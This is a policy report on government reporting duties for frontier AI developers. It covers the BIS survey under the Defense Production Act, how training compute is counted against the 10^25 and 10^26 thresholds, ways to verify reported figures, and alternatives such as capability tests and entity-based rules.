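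BIS normally uses the power to survey an industry at the request of agencies such as the Department of Defense or NASA. Most surveys include questions about employment, suppliers, finances, production and research, and one purpose is to show where the country is losing the ability to make something. In November 2026, for example, the Pentagon and BIS announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers to find out what is holding back 3D printing in defence production, according to Newsroom America.

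BIS planned to collect its AI reports under its existing paperwork approval for these surveys. It estimated that the reports would take all companies 5,000 hours a year in total. That equals two and a half full-time employees, or about 330 hours per company if 15 companies reported. The estimate looks low for reports that include descriptions of security and testing.

### Does a standing safety report fit the Act?

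BIS based its case on the needs of the armed forces and their suppliers. It expected the largest models to improve on the AI that defence manufacturers already use, so the government had to know how many American companies could make such models and whether to encourage more of them. Officials also needed to know how companies tested their models, because an unreliable model in a weapon could kill someone, and how companies protected them, because attackers might disable or manipulate them. Foreign adversaries or terrorists might also use the models, so officials needed the results of tests for dangerous capabilities to judge whether the defence industry required investment in countermeasures.

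BIS's argument gets weaker as it goes on. An industrial survey is meant to count the companies that can make something the military needs. Whether a chatbot helps amateurs make a pathogen has much less to do with what American industry can supply, and the reason BIS gave for asking would justify questions about almost any dangerous product.

BIS could have made a better argument for the last step by quoting more of the Act's definition of "national defense". It quoted the part that includes homeland security but left out the sentence that adds "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". Testing whether a model can break into a power grid's control systems easily fits that wording. Biden's order had already mentioned critical infrastructure.

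Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, argues that the reporting duty went beyond the Act. Mehra reads the phrase about enforcing and administering the Act as limiting the power to collect information to the Act's purpose, which is to secure the supply of goods critical to national defence. Past presidents used the Act for tangible things. Eisenhower expanded the national stockpile of minerals, Ford sped up the Trans-Alaska pipeline, and Trump ordered companies to make ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. AI was not in short supply, and Biden justified the order partly by harms such as fraud, bias and lost jobs, which have little to do with defence. Mehra concludes that the reports were meant to help officials write future regulations.

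Some of this criticism is mistaken. Title I requires the president to find that a material is scarce, but section 705 does not, and officials may need a survey to find out whether there is a shortage. Biden's order covers bias and jobs in other sections, but the tests listed in section 4.2 are about biological weapons, software flaws, influence over events and self-replication.

The suspicion about the real purpose is much harder to dismiss. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) described the information as "vital for ensuring these technologies meet stringent standards for safety and reliability". That is the language of a safety regulator, and neither the Act nor the reporting duty contained any such standards. The threshold is also hard for BIS to explain. Officials who wanted to know which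 models a missile maker could rely on would be unlikely to have started by excluding virtually every model in use. BIS could say that it was preparing for future models, but its case would then depend on predictions, which is one of Mehra's objections. An ordinary survey also ends when the companies have answered, whereas this one would have continued for as long as a company kept training large models.

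Mehra also thinks a court might have applied the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to conclude that Congress gave the executive a power of great economic or political significance unless the statute is clear about it. The Supreme Court used the doctrine against the Environmental Protection Agency in *West Virginia v. EPA*. The economic argument is weak because Mehra gives no figure for the cost and BIS's own estimate was tiny. The political argument is stronger, since state legislators introduced nearly 700 AI bills in 2024, which suggests that people saw AI regulation as a large question that Congress had yet to settle.

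Mehra accepts that a president could probably require AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities in response to specific foreign threats, because courts usually defer to presidents on national security. The two sides disagree less about whether the government may question AI companies under the Act than about what it may ask and why. The requirement to report clusters and planned training runs would probably have survived a legal challenge, because those reports describe industrial capacity. The requirement to report test results would have been more vulnerable, especially for results with no obvious connection to defence production or infrastructure. No court ruled on either requirement before Trump revoked the order.

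Trump's administration has since also used the Act broadly. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, along with money for coal plants and power lines. This gives Biden's case only limited support, because Congress added energy production to the definition of national defence in 1980 but has never added AI.

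### The 2024 survey and the unfinished rule

BIS sent out its survey in January 2024, two days before the deadline in Biden's order. Answering was compulsory only for companies that BIS had identified as developing, or planning to develop, a potential dual-use foundation model. A developer unknown to BIS would have had no duty to come forward. The proposed rule would have corrected this by making companies responsible for notifying BIS.

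Major AI developers and computing providers had submitted their initial answers by September, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. The answers are not public. In its proposal and press release, BIS called the exercise only a "pilot survey" or a mandatory one, and did not say how many companies answered, name them or give any results. It also did not say whether any company had reported a dangerous capability or whether officials had acted in response. Section 705 forbids publishing such answers unless the president decides that withholding them is contrary to the national defence.

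The estimate of zero to 15 companies is a little puzzling, because BIS published it more than seven months after sending out the survey, when it had answers from the companies most likely to be over the thresholds. BIS may have been unsure how to count companies close to the thresholds. It may also have chosen a vague range because an exact number would have revealed something about the answers.

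The proposal appeared in the Federal Register on 11 September 2024, and the public had a month to comment. BIS particularly wanted views on the quarterly schedule, the thresholds, and how to collect and store information that it called "extremely sensitive". It was right to ask about storage, because the draft had companies notify it of their training plans by email.

Trump rescinded Biden's order on the first day of his new term, before BIS had issued a final rule. He did so in Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he told agencies to review what they had done under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy of removing barriers to AI. The proposed rule had cited Biden's order as one of its legal authorities and had copied the order's definitions and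 most of its topics. BIS was no longer under instruction to produce the rule, and the new administration did not want to finish it.

Section 705 and the 2012 delegation remained in effect, however. BIS could still send AI companies a compulsory survey if the administration wanted one and the questions served the purposes of the Act. Since January 2025, the obstacle to federal reporting has been mainly political. The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in Trump's June 2026 order resemble tasks in the order he rescinded.

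### The Act's expiry date

The information power could expire within days, because most of the Defense Production Act is temporary and Congress has to keep renewing it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), Congress did not extend the 30 September 2025 expiry date until November, when it moved the date to 30 January 2026, so most of the Act was not in force for several weeks. In December 2025 Congress moved the date to 30 September 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists the few provisions that do not expire, and section 705 is not among them.

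The Defense Production Act is currently due to expire on 11 December 2026, a date set by a stopgap spending law. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) is a draft of that law, and GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that Trump signed it on 2 September. If Congress does nothing by 11 December, BIS will lose the power to compel answers under the Act from AI companies or anyone else. A lapse would probably be short, because the Act has support in both parties and the administration is spending money under it.

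A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the Defense Production Act to September 2031, temporarily ending this cycle. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but in August the Congressional Research Service found no matching bill in the Senate. The bill would allow a president to use Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. Its sponsors evidently want to restrain presidents who use the Act too broadly, but this restriction would not have stopped Biden's reporting requirement, which did not depend on Title I.

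## How training compute is counted and whom the thresholds catch

Biden's order, the BIS proposal and the state laws that followed all rely on developers to calculate their own training compute. A developer can calculate it from the model and its training data, or from the chips it used. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), written to help companies apply the EU's AI Act, give a formula for each method and explain what to count in far more detail than the US texts do.

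### Counting from the model

The first formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. To process one token, a computer multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many, or four more operations per weight.

Training a model with 10^12 parameters on 2 × 10^13 (20 trillion) tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, 20% over the US threshold. The parameter count here includes only active parameters, the weights the model uses to process each token. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, so a model with five trillion weights might use one trillion at a time. A developer that multiplied by all five trillion would overstate its training compute fivefold.

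Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches Epoch AI's figure. That is well under the US threshold of 10^26 but almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 for its stricter rules.

### Counting from the chips

The second formula is:

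training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into training. In one of the Commission's examples, a language model with a billion parameters took 370,000 hours of H100 time to train. At a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

That result looks too high. By the first formula, a model of that size would have needed more than 100 trillion tokens to use so much compute, about three times as many as any other model in the Commission's examples. The chips probably ran far below 50% utilisation, or some of the hours went on other work. A developer can look up its utilisation in its own records, but an outsider who knows only the chip-hours has to guess. The Commission accepts either method if the developer believes the estimate is accurate to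 within 30%.

### From operations per second to chips

Biden's order set the reporting threshold for clusters at 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of that size would take 11.6 days at full speed, or about 29 days at 40% utilisation, to perform 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold for models. Officials presumably chose the two thresholds to fit together, so that they would learn of any cluster able to train a reportable model in about a month.

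An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so about 101,000 of them reach the threshold of 10^20. Chips work faster with shorter, less precise numbers. An H100's peak speed is about twice as high in an 8-bit format, so about 51,000 chips are enough. A site with 81,000 H100s, the estimated equivalent of Huawei's Horinger campus, would be under the threshold at 16 bits and well over it at 8 bits. Because the order did not name a format, an American owner of such a site could have argued in good faith that it had nothing to report.

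Numerical precision does not change a model's compute total. The Commission tells developers to count all operations equally, whatever the format, and the US definitions refer to "integer or floating-point operations". A developer that switches to 8 bits finishes training sooner, but the total stays the same. Combining the 8-bit peak speed with a utilisation rate measured against the 16-bit peak would double the estimate, so the developer has to use the same format for both.

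### What belongs in the total

The formulas don't determine which computing counts toward a model's total. Suppose Fernhill, the imaginary Delaware company, trains a model with 10^12 active parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^25 operations. It then spends 1.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. The main run alone is under 10^26, but the two stages together come to 1.05 × 10^26.

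Biden's order did not say which stages of training to count. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, counts the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications", according to the definition reproduced by the California Department of Technology. The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, has almost the same rule, so Fernhill's model would be a frontier model under both.

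Suppose that some of the training text was synthetic. Fernhill had an older model of the same size generate ten trillion tokens and kept the best trillion. Generating text takes only two operations per weight per token, because the weights aren't being adjusted, but ten trillion tokens still take 2 × 10^25 operations. Training on the kept tokens takes less than a third as many. The Commission would have Fernhill count the compute used to generate all ten trillion tokens, including those it discarded, unless the data are publicly accessible. That brings the total to 1.25 × 10^26. The California law and the federal bill don't mention synthetic data, and a company close to the threshold would have an obvious reason to leave out the compute used to generate it.

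Developers also abandon a lot of work, and the EU guidelines let them leave out exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data if the only benefit is what the staff learned. If Fernhill restarts from the saved weights of an abandoned run, however, it must count the compute that produced those weights. In California, a company becomes a frontier developer once it has "initiated the training" of a model on which it intends to use enough compute, so Fernhill could have legal duties because of a run it gave up halfway.

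The US texts are least clear about changes to another company's model. The European Commission generally treats a company that modifies a model as responsible for the new version if the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. For Fernhill's model, that would be about 4.2 × 10^25 operations. If the modifying company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold falls to a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24. If Fernhill kept its training compute secret, its customers could therefore become responsible after using less than a tenth as much compute.

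In California, the customer's version might count as a frontier model, because the total includes the original run. But the customer would become a frontier developer only if its own compute met the threshold. The FRONTIER Act is unclear about whose compute counts. Its total also includes compute used for "substantial modification", which the bill defines as a change in how a model is deployed, such as releasing its weights. Such a change takes hardly any compute. The bill leaves more exact criteria to an official in the Commerce Department.

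| | EU guidelines | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Writing synthetic data | Counted, unless the data are public | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Exploratory and failed work | Not counted, unless the model reuses the results | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Training the stronger model used in distillation | Not counted | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
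| Another company's model | Modifier responsible above one third of the original compute | Modifier must itself use more than 10^26 | Unclear |

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The rule on it favors the developer because the new model can benefit considerably from computing that is not counted in its total.

### Three thresholds

The last column of this table assumes 40% utilisation and 16-bit numbers.

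| Threshold | Where it applies | Reason given | H100s needed to reach it in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | EU, as a sign that a model is general-purpose | Typical for a model with a billion parameters trained on a lot of data | 100 |
| 10^25 | EU, for a presumption of "systemic risk" | Compute is a relevant measure for finding models as capable as the most advanced | 10,000 |
| 10^26 | Biden's order, SB 53, FRONTIER Act | To cover the frontier. BIS noted that virtually no model in use in 2024 was above it | 100,000 |

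Only the lowest threshold comes with published calculations. The Commission calculated the training compute of eight small models, with results from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23. It had first proposed a different threshold, but changed it after deciding that some of its examples, which academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research, were unrepresentative. To count as general-purpose, a model above 10^23 must also be able to generate language, or make images or video from text. Even then, it might not count if it can only do something narrow, such as transcribing speech.

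None of these texts connects 10^25 or 10^26 operations to a measured danger. Both numbers are roughly the training compute that the largest models used, or would soon use, when officials chose the thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations.

Officials need a way to adjust the thresholds as frontier models change. The European Commission can adjust the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, and California's technology department must recommend changes every year. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would review the threshold at least every two years but could only raise it. Raising it would exempt companies whose models have become ordinary, but Commerce could not lower it to cover smaller models if better methods made them dangerous.

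### How many models and developers are above the thresholds

In a list that runs to mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 models from 12 developers that were trained with at least 10^25 operations. Only two exceeded 10^26. xAI, now part of SpaceXAI, trained Grok 3 with 4.6 × 10^26 operations, and Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4 with an estimated 1.5 × 10^26, a figure Epoch AI calls speculative.

Many of the other figures are rough too, because developers often don't publish the details. In those cases Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from that of models with similar test scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, so the true figure could be over 10^26 if that estimate is off by as much.

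Public information doesn't allow a complete count of the models above each threshold in 2026. The best substitute is *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), which forecasts the total number of models that will have passed each threshold by the end of 2026.

| | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Epoch AI's list, mid-2025 | 33 | 2 | 0 |
| Median forecast for the end of 2026 | 77 | 24 | 2 |
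| 90% range of the forecast | 51–119 | 12–38 | 0–5 |

The forecast for 10^25 is plausible but perhaps a little high. The models on Epoch AI's list came out over about two years, at roughly 15 a year. At that rate there would be about 55 by now, near the bottom of the range. There would be 77 only if developers had doubled their pace, which they may well have done, given how much hardware they have bought since.

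Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) also forecasts how many notable models will exceed 10^26 operations. It projects about 30 by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its more pessimistic scenario and 80 in its more optimistic one. The two forecasts agree well, but both extend past trends, and the trend has been less regular lately. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI broke the pattern of earlier GPT models with GPT-5, which would otherwise have needed about 10^27 operations for its main run.

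The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in July 2026 was Grok 4, from a year earlier, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. If compute had kept growing fivefold a year, a run should have passed 2 × 10^27 by then. Either growth has slowed or developers have stopped revealing their largest runs. The second is probably at least part of the explanation, because the leading companies have kept adding chips.

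The number of developers is easier to estimate than the number of models. SpaceXAI had the least compute of the five leading American labs at the end of 2025, but it could perform 10^26 operations in about five days if it used all its chips at 40% utilisation. All five labs have very likely trained a model above that threshold, although Meta's largest model on the 2025 list, Llama 4 Behemoth, used only about half that much compute. A few Chinese companies also have enough chips to reach it. A reasonable estimate for December 2026 is between five and ten developers worldwide.

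A small office could read reports from that many companies, but it would struggle if the duty began at 10^23, because Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models likely to be above that level by May 2025. Kumar and Manning expect between 103 and 306 models to exceed even 10^25 by the end of 2028. These counts treat a model and its later refinements as one model, as do the EU guidelines when the same company does the refining. A law that treated every new version as a separate model would produce many more reports.

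### Why regulators start with compute

Training compute does not directly measure what a model can do, and some small models are more dangerous than some large ones. It is still useful for deciding whom to question first, mainly because a developer knows the figure in advance. A company that wants 100,000 chips for a month has to reserve them long before training starts. The Commission therefore expects developers to make an estimate before the main run begins and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate is over 10^25.

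Large amounts of compute are also expensive. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations take about 70 million hours of H100 time. Assuming an hour costs $2 to rent, that is $140 million before salaries and failed experiments. A company would have to plan for that expense, and one that can meet it can also afford to write a report. A university with 100 H100s would need about 80 years to perform that many operations. Most start-ups that adapt other companies' models are also far below the threshold, and can confirm this with a simple calculation. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act add financial tests for the most expensive duties, so a smaller company is exempt from those duties even if it trains a very large model.

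A single total is also simpler than separate limits on model size and the amount of data. With separate limits, a developer could stay under the limit on one quantity by increasing the other.

The EU treats its threshold of 10^25 operations more as an initial screen than the US texts do theirs. A developer above it can try to prove that its model is not among the most advanced, but must comply with the rules in the meantime. Promising good safeguards doesn't help its case. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act have no comparable procedure for individual models, so a model trained with 10^26 operations still counts as a frontier model even if it performs poorly. The EU's approach is fairer, but it requires officials who can judge how advanced a model is.

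Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and want lawmakers to be able to replace compute with another measure, as well as change the number. That seems right, because heavy use of compute is a good reason to question a company, but a model below the threshold may still warrant questions.

### Who could check a reported figure

Regulators in the EU and the United States rely on what developers tell them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that neither had an independent technical way to verify reported figures or detect undisclosed training runs.

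Cloud companies are in the best position to help verify reports, because they already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Suppose a developer reports that it stayed under 10^26 operations, and its only cloud provider billed it for 20 million hours of H100 time. If the developer used a 16-bit format, the report must be true, because the chips could have performed only 7 × 10^25 operations at full speed. In an 8-bit format the maximum is 1.4 × 10^26, so an inspector would have to ask about utilisation. If the bill were for 100 million hours, the developer would need to explain the difference, though the explanation might be innocent, such as experiments or serving customers.

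Ansari rates this kind of check as possible today. But each provider sees only its own customers, so a developer could escape it by dividing its work among several. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI also train largely in their own data centres, where there is no outside provider to ask.

Software can help distinguish AI training from other computing. Ansari describes classifiers that recognised training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Those results come from clusters where nobody was trying to hide anything, and researchers have not systematically tested the method against developers who disguise their work. Electricity use alone is much less precise. It can reveal a large site but can't distinguish training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often it would produce false alarms.

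The ideal check would be a counter on each chip. The H100 already has counters for its operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and a chip's owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take between 18 months and four years to develop, then another four years to spread widely enough. If work had begun when Ansari's paper appeared in April 2026, they would come into general use between late 2031 and 2034.

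Until then, officials must rely mostly on documents. A developer that notifies the Commission must give its compute estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has had the power to request technical documentation and run evaluations, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Documents such as training logs could expose a false figure. An evaluation would be weaker evidence because it measures what a model can do rather than its training compute, and Epoch AI's experience suggests that an estimate of compute from test scores would be rough.

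California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions in the state's law, and it must consider whether people other than the developer could verify who is covered.

An exact compute count matters less for the largest developers. A company that reports 5 × 10^26 operations is over the threshold even if its figure is off by 30%. Under the EU's rules, a company that estimates 8 × 10^24 could be over the threshold even though its estimate is within the permitted margin of error. Unreported large training runs are a more serious problem. Officials who check only the figures companies submit will never find these runs, but cloud companies' billing records might show them.

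## Where compute fails to track capability, and other ways to choose who reports

Training compute becomes a worse guide to danger each year, even if every developer counts it accurately. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less training, and much of their improvement now comes from methods that a count of training operations captures badly or misses. A threshold fixed at 10^26 operations will apply to quite different models in 2028 from those its drafters had in mind.

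### Better algorithms and data

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance. Better training data may account for most of it, so the name is a little misleading. To estimate the rate, researchers often choose a test score, list the models that reached it with less and less compute, and measure how quickly the requirement fell. The results vary wildly because there are few such models for any one score and many developers don't disclose their compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an absurd example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute, which would amount to a 240-million-fold improvement if that pace held for a year.

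More careful estimates still disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found a gain of two to six times a year. Epoch AI's best guess is ten times, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between two and 50. The highest figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how governments could restrain AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how much less compute is needed each year to match a capability that some model already has.

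The table projects four of these rates forward two years, to December 2028. The last column assumes 40% utilisation and 16-bit numbers.

| Progress a year | What 10^26 operations would buy, in today's terms | Compute needed to match a model trained today with 10^26 | H100s needed to do that in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 4 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 25,000 |
| 3× | 9 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 11,000 |
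| 10× | 10^28 | 10^24 | 1,000 |
| 60× | 3.6 × 10^29 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 28 |

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold each year, matching a training run that costs about $140 million today would cost $1.4 million in two years. It might cost only $600,000 if chips keep improving, since Epoch AI finds that AI chips deliver 49% more performance per dollar each year. A well-funded university department could pay that, and the run would use a hundredth of the compute that triggers reporting.

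The higher rates probably exaggerate what a small developer could do, because some innovations help mainly at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The study attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to transformers and to a better balance between model size and training data. A developer with few chips would gain less from both. The evidence is thin, though, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations and the study extrapolated to 10^23.

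Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* adds that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the biggest advances. Some of the measured gain also depends on someone else having trained a bigger model first. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model it was trained to imitate, using 3% of the compute.

New capabilities are therefore likely to keep appearing first in very large training runs, and then to become cheap to reproduce within a few years. A threshold of 10^26 can still give officials early warning of a new danger, but it doesn't show how many other developers have since acquired the same capability.

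The pace may also be increasing. According to Globaia, the independent evaluator METR spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic and found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speedup.

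### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

Most laws count the compute used for reinforcement learning, but they count each operation equally, even though an operation spent on reinforcement learning can improve a model far more than one spent on pre-training. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, compares GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably made by training GPT-4o to reason at length. The extra training probably took less than 10% of the original compute, but the score on a set of graduate-level science questions rose from 48% to 77%, and on hard competition mathematics from 50% to 95%. The same compute spent on more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

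Compute for this kind of training was then growing tenfold every three to five months, or around a thousandfold a year. That rate couldn't last, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) estimated that it would continue for no more than a year or two. The returns have also been uneven. Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) notes that xAI used about 10^26 operations on post-training for Grok 4, enough on its own to reach the US threshold, without a large improvement.

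Developers also improve results through inference scaling, which means using more compute each time a model answers. The model writes out a longer chain of reasoning, or makes many attempts and picks the best. Ord cites an estimate that a tenfold increase in compute per answer is equivalent to a three- to tenfold increase in pre-training. A 10,000-fold increase is four tenfold steps, so it would match an 81- to 10,000-fold increase in pre-training if the gains held up. In Ord's example, which is in the upper part of that range, a model trained with 10^24 operations might perform like one trained with 10^27. The gains often level off before then, but OpenAI's o3 could already use 10,000 times as much compute on a task as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model.

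If an ordinary answer costs one cent, answering the same question with 10,000 times the compute costs $100. A company with millions of customers couldn't offer that routinely, but somebody who wanted to make a weapon might need only a few good answers and would be willing to pay for them. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, the $100 answer would cost between $1 and $4 in two years.

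Inference scaling works best where the model can check its own answers, as in mathematics and programming. It therefore suits hacking, where an attack on a test machine either works or fails, much better than pathogen design, where checking an answer requires laboratory work.

Epoch AI reports that the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, against six for non-reasoning models. Over the same period, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 (Epoch AI, 2025). Ansari (2026) found in *Beyond Training* that neither the EU's threshold nor the one in Biden's order accounts for compute used after training. The EU partly makes up for this by telling developers, in its code of practice, to allow for inference when they assess risk.

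### The dispute over compute as a first filter

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, called compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker argued that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which scale, or therefore know where to set a threshold. Hooker also argued that small models kept overtaking large ones. For example, Aya 23 8B easily beat BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters.

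That comparison is weaker than it looks, because a smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one. A model with eight billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10^23 operations, nearly twice as many as a model with 176 billion parameters trained on 370 billion tokens. Parameter count would be a bad way to choose who reports, but no law proposes using it alone. Hooker's point about better data and training methods has held up well, and it doesn't depend on parameter counts.

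In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defended the thresholds but conceded that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute usually reduces a model's prediction errors, fewer errors usually mean more ability, and more ability usually means more risk, but each link is loose. They wanted to use compute only as an "initial filter" to decide which companies should notify the government and test their models. The test results would then determine what safeguards a company needed. They objected that Hooker's essay judged thresholds on a purpose that thresholds should never have served.

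Hooker was soon proved right about inference, as OpenAI announced o1 six weeks after the essay appeared. Heim and Koessler had expected any change in the relationship between compute and risk to be gradual. They also advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much and, in nearly every case they knew of, no more than about 14%. Within about a year, xAI was reportedly using roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for pre-training. California and the EU were wise to count compute from the later stages as well.

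Heim and Koessler's main claim has held up better than their forecasts. Ord, Ansari and Epoch AI describe the problems at length but still see a use for thresholds as a first screen, partly because the companies with the most chips tend to make the most capable models. Hooker's prediction that thresholds would fail to reduce risk is hard to judge in the United States because BIS never finished its rule.

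Hooker's objection is much stronger against a law that makes large models expensive to release than against one that requires companies to answer questions. A crude measure is good enough for deciding which companies must answer, as long as officials have another way to find the models it misses.

### Harmless models caught, dangerous models missed

A company that reports on a harmless model loses some staff time, and BIS estimated that a year of reporting would have taken each company a few hundred hours. If a dangerous model goes unreported, officials may first hear of it after an attack. The second error is so much worse that a law requiring only reports should have a fairly low threshold, limited mainly by how many reports officials can read. On the median forecast, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would raise the number of models ever covered by the end of 2026 from 24 to 77,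 which a modest office could handle. Heim and Koessler similarly argue that stricter duties should have higher thresholds.

A lower threshold would cover general models that fall just below the current one, but it would do little about small specialised models. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill in 2024, he warned that such models might become "equally or even more dangerous" than the large ones, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

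Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a compute threshold made sense for biology at all. They distinguished single-task tools, such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, from language models trained on biological sequences, such as ESM3. The single-task tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general models, and their abilities depend more on the quality of the data. Researchers have also published little on whether more compute reliably makes either kind of biological model more capable.

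The Biden order's separate threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models was a reasonable guess in 2023, and by mid-2024 one model had probably crossed it. At $2 an hour for an H100, a run that size costs about $140,000, which many laboratories could afford. A dangerous tool might need far less compute. Applying 10^23 to every kind of model would be worse, because the reports on the few biological models would be hard to find among those on hundreds of chatbots.

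For biological models, training data might be a better trigger for reporting than compute. A developer knows before training starts whether it will use the genomes of viruses that infect people, and the answer doesn't change when algorithms improve. Officials would have to list the sensitive data and keep the list current, and they would still depend on small laboratories knowing about the rule.

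### Capability tests

The most direct alternative is to test what a model can do. A government could require a report on any model that can, say, break into a well-defended test network without help. The NSA's test under Trump's June 2026 order takes this general approach.

A test needs a finished model, so it comes too late to give notice of a planned training run or to show a developer that the weights need protection during training. Somebody also has to choose the tasks, the pass mark and the conditions. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that scores may depend on the software around the model and on how much inference compute the testers allow, so a low score may show only that they allowed too little. For this reason, Ord wants tests to assume a large inference compute budget.

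The same paper discusses a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, based on how quickly successive models improve. It concedes that this measure is backward-looking, because by the time a jump in performance is visible, the model that made it is already available to help build the next one.

If only dangerous models have to be reported, every developer must test its models to find out whether it has to report, including thousands that plainly don't. Testing everything would be far more burdensome than estimating compute by multiplying parameters by tokens. Capability tests therefore work better as a second stage, for models that have already crossed a compute threshold or that officials have some other reason to suspect. The EU's power to designate smaller models already allows for this.

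### Revenue, research spending and users

A law could instead require selected companies to report on everything they build. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Ord thinks that inference scaling strengthens the case for it. A developer could use large amounts of inference to train a much better model and reserve it for its own staff, so outsiders might not know it existed. A reporting duty attached to the company would apply whether or not it released the model.

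Revenue is the easiest measure of size, because accountants already calculate it and auditors check it, but it lags behind a company's growth. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025. Since the annualised figure was only $1 billion at the start of 2025, Anthropic may have earned less than $500 million in 2024. A law with a $500 million test based on the previous year's revenue, as in California, might therefore have exempted Anthropic for all of 2025, the year it released Claude Opus 4. The test also favours companies that give their models away, and new laboratories that have rich investors but nothing yet to sell.

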